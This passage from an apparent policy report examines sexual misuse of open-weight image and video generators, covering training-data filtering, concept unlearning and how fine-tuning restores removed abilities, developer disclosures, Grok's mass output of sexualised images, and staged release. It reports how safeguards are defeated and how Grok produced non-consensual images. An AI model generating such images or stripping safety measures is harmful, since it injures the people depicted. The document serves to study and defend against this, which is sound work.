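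However, version 2 was unpopular for non-sexual uses too. It had about 1/80 as many non-sexual derivatives as version 1.x, and about 1/200 as many sexual ones. With the same mix of sexual and non-sexual derivatives as version 1.x, it would have had about 460 sexual ones instead of 186. The change in mix therefore accounts for a reduction of about 60%, which is substantial but much smaller than the raw counts suggest. The rest of the gap comes from people avoiding the model altogether, and the filter is only one possible reason for that.

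Lower quality is another possible explanation, since bad portraits would put off illustrators as well as abusers. But it was a side effect of filtering rather than a separate cause. When Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, it acknowledged that its filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made good pictures of people harder to generate. By then, it had made the filter less strict.

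The changed architecture is a more serious alternative explanation. Version 2 had a new text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers the image generator can use. A Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues called version 2 "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". A filter for adult pictures shouldn't remove a painter's style, so the new encoder probably recognised fewer names. SDXL changed the architecture again and became popular, which shows that users will accept a new design. But SDXL also brought back the old encoder alongside a new one, so its success doesn't settle whether the encoder or the filter mattered more.

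Users' preferences may have magnified the filter's effect. Another Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images. If those people also built many of the tools that others relied on, their departure would have meant fewer harmless derivatives too. A few posts are not enough evidence to tell how often this happened.

The availability of version 1.x probably made the gap much larger. Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using a model that already had DreamBooth and a growing set of other tools, so few people had a reason to retrain the new one. The counts are therefore good evidence that people chose another model, but not that they made fewer abusive pictures. Still, many people moved to SDXL while version 1.x was available, so an older alternative doesn't stop people from adopting a new model that does what they want.

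SDXL is weaker evidence for filtering than it appears. Stability AI's technical report did not describe the sexual content in the model's training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company resumed training on such content, partly from how much people used SDXL to generate it. That is plausible, but the same usage can't also be independent evidence that unfiltered data leads to sexual use.

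The comparison therefore rests mainly on one filtered model. The filter is still the most likely reason for the lower sexual share, since general faults would have deterred all users about equally. However, later studies cited by Creţu and colleagues found that version 2 models could still generate explicit images.

### Filters that achieved less

Alibaba also reported filtering the training data for Wan, the video model that became popular for sexual content. Its technical report has one sentence on the subject, stating that the company scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. The report doesn't give the cut-off score or the amount removed, and Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users overcame it. A lenient cut-off could have left a great deal of sexual content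 in the data, but users also had good reason to add any missing ability themselves, because Wan was the leading open video model.

Creţu and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. They tested a recommendation from child-safety organisations, including Thorn, that developers remove pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

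The first difficulty is identifying which pictures show children. Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automated methods. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one dataset, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. In a collection of two billion pictures, a filter that missed 6% of those showing children would leave millions of them in.

They then trained models with and without the filter, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Because testing for CSAM would be illegal, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two things. Human raters judged the pictures. The researchers measured difficulty as the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which

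1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. The children in their pictures did look about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed most of this protection, and the filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. The filter made no measurable difference when the researchers fine-tuned models to depict a particular child.

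A better detector would not solve the problem for open weights. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by choosing a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The model could not draw it from any prompt they tried, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. "None" is fair for somebody determined enough to fine-tune, and their experiment measures what such a person can do. The Stable Diffusion comparison reflects what a large community chose to do, though it doesn't isolate the cause. Both results can be right, because a barrier that is easy to overcome may still divert people who have a more convenient model available. This matters less for CSAM because,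 as Creţu and colleagues stress, offenders are highly motivated and may share the work.

The experiment also doesn't directly test a filter like Stability AI's, which removed sexual pictures. Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children instead because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". A filter for sexual pictures could also protect adult victims of NCII, whom removing pictures of children would not help. The experiment's models were much smaller than commercial ones, and glasses are a simpler addition than the sexual content they stand in for.

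Filtering makes image generators less useful to harmless users. The filter removed about 27% of all pictures in each dataset, and with one dataset it made playgrounds harder to generate, presumably because playground pictures usually include children. Earlier researchers trained an image generator without any pictures of people and could not get it to draw a person at all, but few people would want such a limited model. The computing required is less of a problem. Labelling 34 million pictures took eight processors nine days, so two billion would take about 4,200 processor-days at the same rate, which a large company could afford.

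### Removing an ability after training

Developers can also try to remove an ability from a finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Researchers call this unlearning or concept erasure. To test whether the removal lasts, they first check that the model no longer generates the concept and still generates other things well. They then fine-tune the model, generate pictures at intervals, and use a classifier to count how many show the concept. The fine-tuning pictures may show the removed concept, as an abuser's would, or something unrelated.

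Even fine-tuning on unrelated pictures can restore an ability that a developer removed from a model, as Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unstable Unlearning* with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. An illustrator who fine-tuned such a model on her own drawings could bring the ability back without meaning to or noticing.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after harmless fine-tuning. The methods' robustness scores, where higher is better, ranged from 0.149 to 0.980. The best method averaged only 0.740 after fine-tuning on captions in other languages. Image quality improved for all eleven methods, so a developer who checked only quality could easily miss the loss of safety. The smaller sets of methods it tested on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 had similar weaknesses.

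These scores are useful for ranking methods but hard to interpret otherwise, because they don't seem to match the paper's formula. The formula gives 0.5 to a model whose safety doesn't change, yet one method scored 1.000 in one test even though it produced almost no unsafe pictures to begin with and so had almost no room to improve.

Some removed concepts return much sooner than others during fine-tuning. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), the worst case was a golf ball, which reappeared after the model was fine-tuned on only 50 unrelated pictures. With the same removal method, Van Gogh's style did not return until the sixth checkpoint. The researchers suggest that a model stores an object more compactly than a style, so fewer weights have to change to restore it.

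Aladawi and colleagues then added a short hardening step. It identifies the directions in which weight changes affect pictures that look like the removed concept, and keeps its own updates out of those directions. This delayed the golf ball's return from the first to the fourth checkpoint. The researchers counted a concept as back when the classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and a second measure agreed. By that standard, Van Gogh's style never returned, and they report "complete protection". Hardening lowered the style's peak recognition rate from 71.4% to 28.6%, a large improvement but only just below the threshold. For another removal method, hardening did not delay the golf ball's return at all.

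All these tests used harmless fine-tuning. It is harder to resist somebody who trains the model on the removed concept itself. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one approach, which simulates later fine-tuning while removing the concept. If somebody tries to teach the model that concept again, related harmless concepts deteriorate too, which makes relearning harder.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, instead alternate between two kinds of training. One keeps the model good at harmless pictures. The other minimises this quantity:

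−(error on harmful pictures) + β × (distance between the model's internal signals and random noise)

The first term makes the model worse at the harmful concept. The second scrambles any information about it left inside the model, which fine-tuning could otherwise recover. The coefficient β sets the weight of the second term.

The often-cited result that a model resisted 2,500 steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning on sexual pictures comes from Abdalla and colleagues. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 sexual pictures, half to build the defence and half to attack it, and show sample pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The protected model produced noise or failed pictures when prompted for sexual content, but could still learn a harmless subject.

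The published samples end at 2,500 steps, so the defence might last longer or fail soon afterwards. Sample pictures also don't give a failure rate, and an attacker could have far more than 20 pictures. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of a lighter kind of fine-tuning in 16 minutes, so a defence would have to withstand far more than 2,500 steps to delay an attacker much.

The same method's results on painting styles suggest how it may weaken. It blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures but still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. If sexual content behaved the same way, the model might reproduce pictures an abuser already had without being able to depict a new victim. That would still be useful protection, but nobody has shown that it would hold. Abdalla and colleagues protected against one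 concept at a time, and they warn that more sophisticated fine-tuning could defeat the method.

In late 2026, researchers were still trying to make removal survive ordinary use. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning barely changes some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate parts of a prompt and picture to one another. If a removal method alters these heads, later fine-tuning tends to return them towards their original state. Li and colleagues therefore leave these heads unchanged and alter other parts of the model. They report that removed concepts return less readily after several common kinds of fine-tuning, but they designed the method for fine-tuning unrelated to the removed concept.

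Tests of unlearning can be misleading even before any fine-tuning. An image generator starts each picture from random noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model can pass a test from one starting point and still produce unsafe pictures from others. A developer relying on unlearning would have to test many starting points, then repeat the tests after both harmless and hostile fine-tuning.

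### What developers disclose

Few developers report building safeguards into their models' weights. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten video model families they studied, and wrote to the developers.

| Measure | Models whose developers reported it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2, one of them only by email |
| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 |
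| Testing for sexual content | 2, one of them only by email |
| Testing after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 |

The most common safeguard was the licence, which does not change the model itself. Cosmos's developers gave the most detailed account of testing, in which they described trying to make the model generate sexual content and CSAM.

A developer that reports no safeguards may still have used some. The developers of CogVideoX had published nothing about filtering or testing, but said by email that they had done both, without explaining how. Kamachee and colleagues also read only English-language reports, and some of the developers work mainly in other languages.

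Whether developers disclose safeguards doesn't predict misuse either. Mochi 1 had an unusually low share of sexual content, but its developers reported none of the measures in the table, while Alibaba reported a filter for Wan. Without knowing what each developer did, researchers can't tell whether Mochi 1 had better safeguards or appealed less to people who make sexual videos.

The German company Black Forest Labs disclosed much more when it released the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, in June 2025. It said it had filtered several kinds of explicit content out of the initial training data, worked with IWF to remove known CSAM from later training data, and then used targeted fine-tuning to suppress abusive output. Outside testers tried to get successive versions to produce CSAM and NCII, using written prompts and uploaded pictures, and the company reported that the released version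 resisted these attempts better than similar open models.

This is the company's own account, and the tests it describes did not include fine-tuning the model to restore what the company had suppressed. Hawkins and colleagues counted likeness adapters for the earlier, August 2024 version of Flux, so their figures don't show whether these measures worked.

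## Released models compared with closed services

To judge a release, one has to ask both what people did with the model and what they would have done without it. Some would have used Photoshop or an older face-swap tool, some would have tried a closed service, and some would not have bothered.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open release as the extra harm it makes possible beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. The paper assesses this risk in six steps, based on threat analysis in computer security, and applies them to digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

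| Step | Question | Their answer for NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk | What happens without open models? | People already used Photoshop and face-swap tools, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Platforms can remove images, but the older software is widespread and runs on ordinary computers |
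| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | People can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result |
| Ease of defence | Could new defences cope? | Stopping the spread of general models is mostly not feasible, but acting against models tailored for NCII is |
| Uncertainty | What might undermine the analysis? | Misuse can move to small or encrypted platforms, and people will keep misusing models already released |

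"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and that plausible defences seemed hard. The paper's standard for evidence was strict, and it found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies it checked, which covered areas from phishing to biosecurity.

The answer to the fourth step depends on what one compares the release with. Released image generators clearly added to what people could already do with Photoshop, which takes time and skill. Whether they added much to what people could do with a closed service depends on how good that service's safeguards are, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer.

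Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose that two equally good video models would lead to 1,000 abusive videos a month if only one were public, and 1,050 if both were. Whoever releases second adds just 50 a month and can truthfully call the marginal risk small, but only because the other model is already public. If each developer expects the other to release anyway, both can justify releasing, and neither feels responsible for the resulting 1,050 videos. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release adds, but it can't determine who should have held back. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it provides no way to weigh the risk against the benefits of releasing and covers only known kinds of misuse.

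### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

The closest thing to a real comparison is between DALL-E 2, which OpenAI launched in April 2022, and Stable Diffusion, which was released four months later. Both could make roughly photorealistic pictures from a written description, but OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private.

Kamachee and colleagues list the other precautions OpenAI reported. It filtered sexual pictures out of the training data and had outsiders test the model for misuse. It blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and checked the finished images. Users had to register with a verified email address and say what they wanted the model for, and OpenAI suspended accounts that looked suspicious.

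Researchers got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people on a large scale. Within days of Stable Diffusion's release, people were posting nude images of celebrities made with it.

Some of this large gap may be due to training data rather than access, because OpenAI had filtered its data and the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.x had not. The share of sexual content was lower among derivatives of Stable Diffusion 2, which had open weights but filtered data, and this suggests that filtering matters.

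DALL-E 2's clean record is partly a result of Stable Diffusion's availability. From August 2022, anyone who wanted to make abusive images could use Stable Diffusion, which was easier than getting around OpenAI's filters. If nobody had released an open model, more people would have tried to get around those filters, and some would probably have succeeded.

Researchers can also see much less of how people use a closed service. Only OpenAI had the full record of requests to its service, while anyone could count Stable Diffusion's derivatives on public sites. This limited visibility is unlikely to have hidden abuse on a similar scale, because the images would have turned up on forums.

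Part of the gap comes from access. Training an adapter to generate images of a classmate requires either the model's weights or a developer willing to do the training on its own servers. Stable Diffusion's users had the weights, and much of the later abuse of private individuals depended on having them.

### Grok's nine days

The operator of DALL-E 2, a closed service, tried to prevent abuse. Elon Musk's company xAI did much less to prevent abuse of its chatbot, Grok. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly.

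In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

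Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, drew a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the CCDH's counts. AI Forensics published the third estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

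| Source | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not given |

The estimates are closer than they seem. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which comes to about 43% of all the images, close to the New York Times figure. CCDH's share is higher partly because it also counts men and children.

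None of these estimates is a count of NCII. CCDH classed swimwear as sexual, so Musk's own bikini picture would be included, and nobody could check whether each person shown was real or had consented. The estimates also leave out anything made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

CCDH estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children by scaling up from 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" CSAM images. This treats the central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image would meet the legal definition. Even the low end of the range is more than twice the number of realistic AI-made images and videos that IWF confirmed in all of 2025, though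 IWF applies a stricter test.

The hourly figures are also inconsistent. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of over 6,700 images an hour, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751. But 1.8 million images in nine days averages about 8,300 an hour, which is higher than the reported peak. The people counting must have used different definitions or missed some posts. By any of these counts, Grok posted thousands of sexualised images an hour.

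MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its most popular in 2023, after five years online. At the average rate the New York Times reported, Grok posted that many images in a little over five hours. These counts alone don't show which did more harm. An image of somebody in a bikini is usually less harmful than an explicit video, but people had to go looking for MrDeepFakes, while Grok's pictures appeared in the comments on an ordinary social network, where the woman pictured and people who knew her could easily see them.

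### Why it happened so fast

Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed the scale of Grok's misuse to its built-in distribution through X. That seems right, because the ability was not new. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 404 Media article from earlier in 2025 about Grok being used to undress women in images posted publicly on X. With openly released models, people need time to write interfaces, train adapters and find an audience. Grok was available from the start to X's users, who only had to reply to a post to request an image.

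The usual measures gave little warning. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues calculated a share ratio of 0.58 for Grok's video generator, using the same Reddit forums they had used for open models. This was well below the ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion. Forum posts reflect what enthusiasts choose to discuss, so they are a poor guide to what a much larger public will do once a famous person makes misuse look like a joke.

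xAI was also badly prepared. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, at a company whose chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X has to assess the risks of its services every year under the EU's Digital Services Act, and none of its three reports so far had mentioned Grok.

### What xAI changed, and what it left

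On 8 January X restricted image creation by the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Ding and colleagues point out that free users could still make images on Grok's website and in its app, which the restriction didn't cover.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to Mahima Kapoor's DW article *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026), X also blocked users from generating such pictures within X where they are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the Grok app and website still made sexual images in private.

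Reuters tested Grok twice after these changes, using clothed photographs of its own reporters. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop that could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the same or nearly identical prompts, so their safeguards worked against at least these. But Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis, so the safeguards aren't perfect.

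Apple got further changes by threatening to remove Grok from its App Store. It rejected xAI's first update as inadequate and accepted a second, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. By April people could reportedly still get around the safeguards, but nobody had recently seen images on the scale of January's, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

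Regulators were much slower than Apple. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and it was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with each other or find through a search. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not finished it by early December.

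### Speed, scale and control

| | Closed service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Every user gets a new feature at once | First misuse within days, but easy tools take weeks or months |
| Scale | Up to what the operator's servers and rules allow | Limited by users' hardware and skill, until somebody builds an app |
| Logging | The operator can record every request | The developer sees nothing by default |
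| Reversibility | The operator can change the model or switch it off | The developer can change only future versions |
| Whose will matters | The operator's, for as long as the service runs | The developer's before release, then everybody else's |

Grok produced more harmful images in nine days than any open lineage is known to have produced in its first nine, so closed services don't always cause harm more slowly than released models. But X cut the volume sharply by changing one rule, whereas people who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 could still use it after Runway deleted it. Neither a rule change nor a deletion removes images that people have already saved or shared.

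xAI could have acted on the first day and took nine. A closed service gives its operator the option of stopping abuse, and whether that is worth anything depends on the operator. The same is true of logs. ElevenLabs could trace the fake Biden call to an account because it kept records and was willing to look.

Outsiders can put pressure on the company that runs a closed service. Apple could threaten xAI, and governments could block Grok, because one company controlled it. No company has that control over a model on thousands of private computers. Over several years, this difference probably matters more than how fast misuse spreads at first. Grok's public flood of images was largely over within weeks, but Stable Diffusion was still the main source of synthetic images on the 4chan board more than three years after its release.

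### Whether restraint is pointless once tools exist

Wan and Stable Diffusion are already public, and nobody can recall them. Developers can therefore object that if they safeguard or withhold their next model, they will lose users while abusers keep using the old ones. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It has some force against the goal of eliminating non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and Kapoor and colleagues accept that safeguards on future models won't stop the misuse of existing ones.

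Kamachee and colleagues reply that most harm reduction works by making harmful acts more difficult. Many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if a tool is hard to find or use. They compare this with online piracy, where determined users can still find pirated films. They cite a 2023 study which concluded that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, and a 2017 study which found that users made more legal purchases when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

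These results support the general claim that people respond to small obstacles, but the analogy with piracy is loose. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal way to get a nude picture of a classmate who hasn't agreed to one. A frustrated user either gives up or finds another abusive tool, and we can't tell from the piracy studies which is more common.

The percentages from piracy also can't be applied directly to image misuse. A 12% rise in legal sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 12%. If people bought 100 copies of a film and pirated 300, 12 extra sales would account for only 4% of the piracy, although other pirates may have stopped without buying anything. A single picture can also do most of the harm to a victim, while a single pirated copy costs a studio very little.

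The piracy studies are also about search results, so they give fairly good support for asking hosts and search engines to make abusive models harder to find, but much weaker support for asking a developer to withhold weights. The piracy analogy may even be too pessimistic about withholding weights, because an old image or video model falls behind newer ones, while an old pirated copy of a film is as good as a new one. Withholding a better model therefore keeps abusers on worse tools for a while.

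Grok is better evidence than piracy of whether restraint matters when other tools exist. In December 2025 people already had nudification sites, some of them free, and anyone with the right graphics card could run Wan. Yet the Grok account's output rose fourteenfold in nine days, and fell again when X charged for access, even though free alternatives were still available. If existing tools had made restraint pointless, adding one more should have changed little. Some of the rise came from curiosity and jokes, and nobody measured how many users moved to Grok's app or to other sites afterwards. But many people were evidently willing to make these pictures when it took one public reply, and had not bothered to find another tool before.

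## How staged release works and what a delay buys

A developer can withhold a model's weights temporarily. In a staged release, it widens access step by step and uses the time between steps to look for misuse and prepare for it. The best-known early attempt used a text-generating model.

### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI published only the smallest at first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the other three in May, August and November.

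In the meantime, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access. Cornell University, for example, studied how susceptible readers are to disinformation written by language models, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned. OpenAI also published sample text from all four versions so that others could train detectors, and it monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns.

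Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on the forums but no sign that anyone had carried it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They attribute the early interest to press coverage and admit that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. For most of the nine months, the public also had only the smaller versions, which OpenAI released first because it thought them less useful for abuse. A few months without visible misuse of a weak model are therefore little evidence of how people would use a strong one.

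OpenAI also learned that vetting is slow. It had to negotiate each partner's agreement separately, and it suggested that researchers instead go through one check that covers several models. Adding partners raises the chance of a leak. If each partner had a 1% chance of leaking the model, four partners would give about a 4% chance of at least one leak, and a hundred would give 63%.

Before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and its later enquiries mostly failed. Two copies of GPT-2 came from students. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish his after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs in August under the title "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", partly to show that replication was possible. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy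 no longer worked, because determined people could rebuild the full model from what was already public.

The Brown students' copy was the most practical criticism of OpenAI's caution. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objects to the method of releasing smaller models first. A smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless writing, so limiting its size is a very imprecise way to control what people do with it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, warn that holding back research can alarm the public by making an advance look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's finding about press coverage gives that warning some support, since the announcement seems to have prompted much of the talk of misuse.

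### Other ways to widen access

Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote during GPT-2's release and were mainly concerned with fake audio, pictures and video. They point out that a developer can choose what to release, when, and to whom. It could set a date, review the risks every two months, or wait for an outside event, such as someone else publishing the same technology.

They argue for acting early because of what they call the access ratchet. Once a tool is easy to use and abusers have found it worthwhile, its spread is generally irreversible. Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expression in live video, had not been turned into an easy-to-use product after three years, and its makers had kept the code private. The face-swap code on Reddit became an easy-to-use app in about three weeks.

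Shevlane proposed "structured access", which lets people use a model in limited ways without owning a copy. Trying to publish only the safe part of a model rarely works. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

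Solaiman, the GPT-2 report's lead author, later placed staged release on her six-level scale of access and warned that a leak can end it before researchers have time to study the model. Stable Diffusion also began with a hosted stage, but its weights leaked 12 days later. Serious research into a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

### Five stages for an image editor

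Nobody has agreed on a standard procedure. A cautious company with a new image editor could proceed like this:

| Stage | What the company can learn | What should stop the next step | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | What the model can do when staff try to misuse it | Staff can get abusive images with little effort | Everything |
| Vetted users | Weaknesses that staff missed | Outsiders keep getting past the safeguards | Their access, if they never had the weights |
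| Monitored service | How often the public attempts abuse | More abuse than the company can block | Filters, accounts and the service itself |
| Fine-tuning service | What people want to teach the model | A little training defeats the safeguards | Any fine-tuned version on its servers |
| Weights | Which derivatives appear in public | No further step to stop | Only its future versions |

The reliability of internal tests depends on the number and variety of attempts. If testers try 300 times to make an abusive image and always fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. At that rate, a million attempts by the public could produce 10,000 abusive images. The company should also test versions that its staff have fine-tuned, which none of the ten video developers discussed earlier reported doing.

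Vetted users can show a company what is possible but not how common misuse will be, because the company chose people it trusted. It first learns what the public wants when it opens the monitored service. AI Forensics put non-working image editors online and collected over a thousand requests within a week, most of them sexual. A company with a working service could learn the same thing about as fast while blocking the requests.

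Blocked requests predict misuse after the weights are released better than successful requests do, because people who download the weights won't be subject to the company's filter. If a service blocks all of a thousand attempts at misuse, its filter is good, but those attempts are still a reason to hesitate before publishing the weights. Even hosted access isn't fully reversible, since people keep the images they have made and can use a model's output to train an imitation.

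The fine-tuning service is the closest the company can get to open weights while keeping control. Customers send their pictures, and the company trains the model on its own servers and keeps the resulting model. Shevlane suggests the company could vet each proposed change. It would see how many customers upload photographs of one real person, and it could check whether ordinary training weakens the safeguards, as it often did in the unlearning studies. But customers who know the company is watching won't behave like people running the model on their own computers, so staff still have to imitate a determined attacker.

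Publishing the weights ends most of this control, and Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice shows that reversing a release soon afterwards achieves little. A company should therefore write down, before it has any results, which findings would stop it from moving to each stage. Otherwise it can explain away whatever it finds, and the stages only delay the release until a fixed date.

### A simple model of delay

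A simple calculation can illustrate how much misuse a delay prevents. Let *m* be the misuse that publishing the weights would add each month, *S* the number of months the developer waits, and *R* the number of months until somebody else releases an equally capable open model. Then:

misuse avoided = *m* × min(*S*, *R*)

A delay prevents misuse until the developer releases the model or a rival publishes an equally good one, whichever comes first. Suppose the release would add 100 abusive videos a month. If the developer waits six months but a rival publishes after four, the delay prevents 400 videos rather than 600, because abusers can use the rival's model for the last two months.

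If a delay works only until someone else releases a similar model, OpenAI's nine-month delay with GPT-2 gained at most six months, because students at Brown published their version in August. Withholding the weights of DALL-E 2 gained about four months, until Stable Diffusion came out.

Misuse also takes time to build up, because people first have to write interfaces and train adapters. If a model's misuse grows from ten videos in the first month to a steady 100 a month after a year, a four-month delay moves the whole build-up back by four months. The total over several years then falls by four months of misuse at the steady rate, or 400 videos. The right value for *m* is therefore the rate once the tools have matured, which nobody knows when the decision is made.

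The developer can also use the delay to fix the model. If a fix prevents a share *f* of the remaining misuse, its extra value is:

*f* × *m* × (*R* − *S*), when *S* is less than *R*

If *f* is 25%, the delay lasts two months and a rival model appears after four, waiting prevents 200 videos and the fix prevents another 50. If the developer takes six months, the fix prevents no additional videos in this calculation, because abusers already have an unfixed alternative. In practice, some people would use the fixed model anyway, out of habit or because it is better at other things. Even so, a modest fix finished in two months can prevent more misuse than a thorough one that takes a year.

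Preparations outside the model can stay useful after a rival releases its own model, because a detector, a software repair or a quicker way for victims to get images removed also helps against that model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this view of cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. There is much less to repair in the case of intimate images, because photographs can't be patched the way software can.

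Waiting also postpones benefits. A monitored service already provides many of them, so the cost is limited to what people can do only with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. If *b* stands for the monthly value of such uses, the cost of the delay is:

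benefits postponed = *b* × min(*S*, *R*)

The same limit applies, because the farmers can also switch to the rival's model after *R* months. Waiting longer than that does the public little good or harm, and mainly hurts the developer, whose users have gone elsewhere. Up to that point, the choice depends on whether *m* outweighs *b*, and no formula can compare harassment with crop diagnoses.

*R* also depends on what other developers decide. If the rival in the example also agreed to wait six months, the same delay would gain six months instead of four. This is the reverse of the problem with marginal risk, where each developer could excuse its release by pointing to the other's. Ovadya and Whittlestone expect some participants to break such agreements, because publishing while everyone else waits gives them an advantage. A developer that expects to wait alone should use the four-month figure.

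### How soon open models catch up

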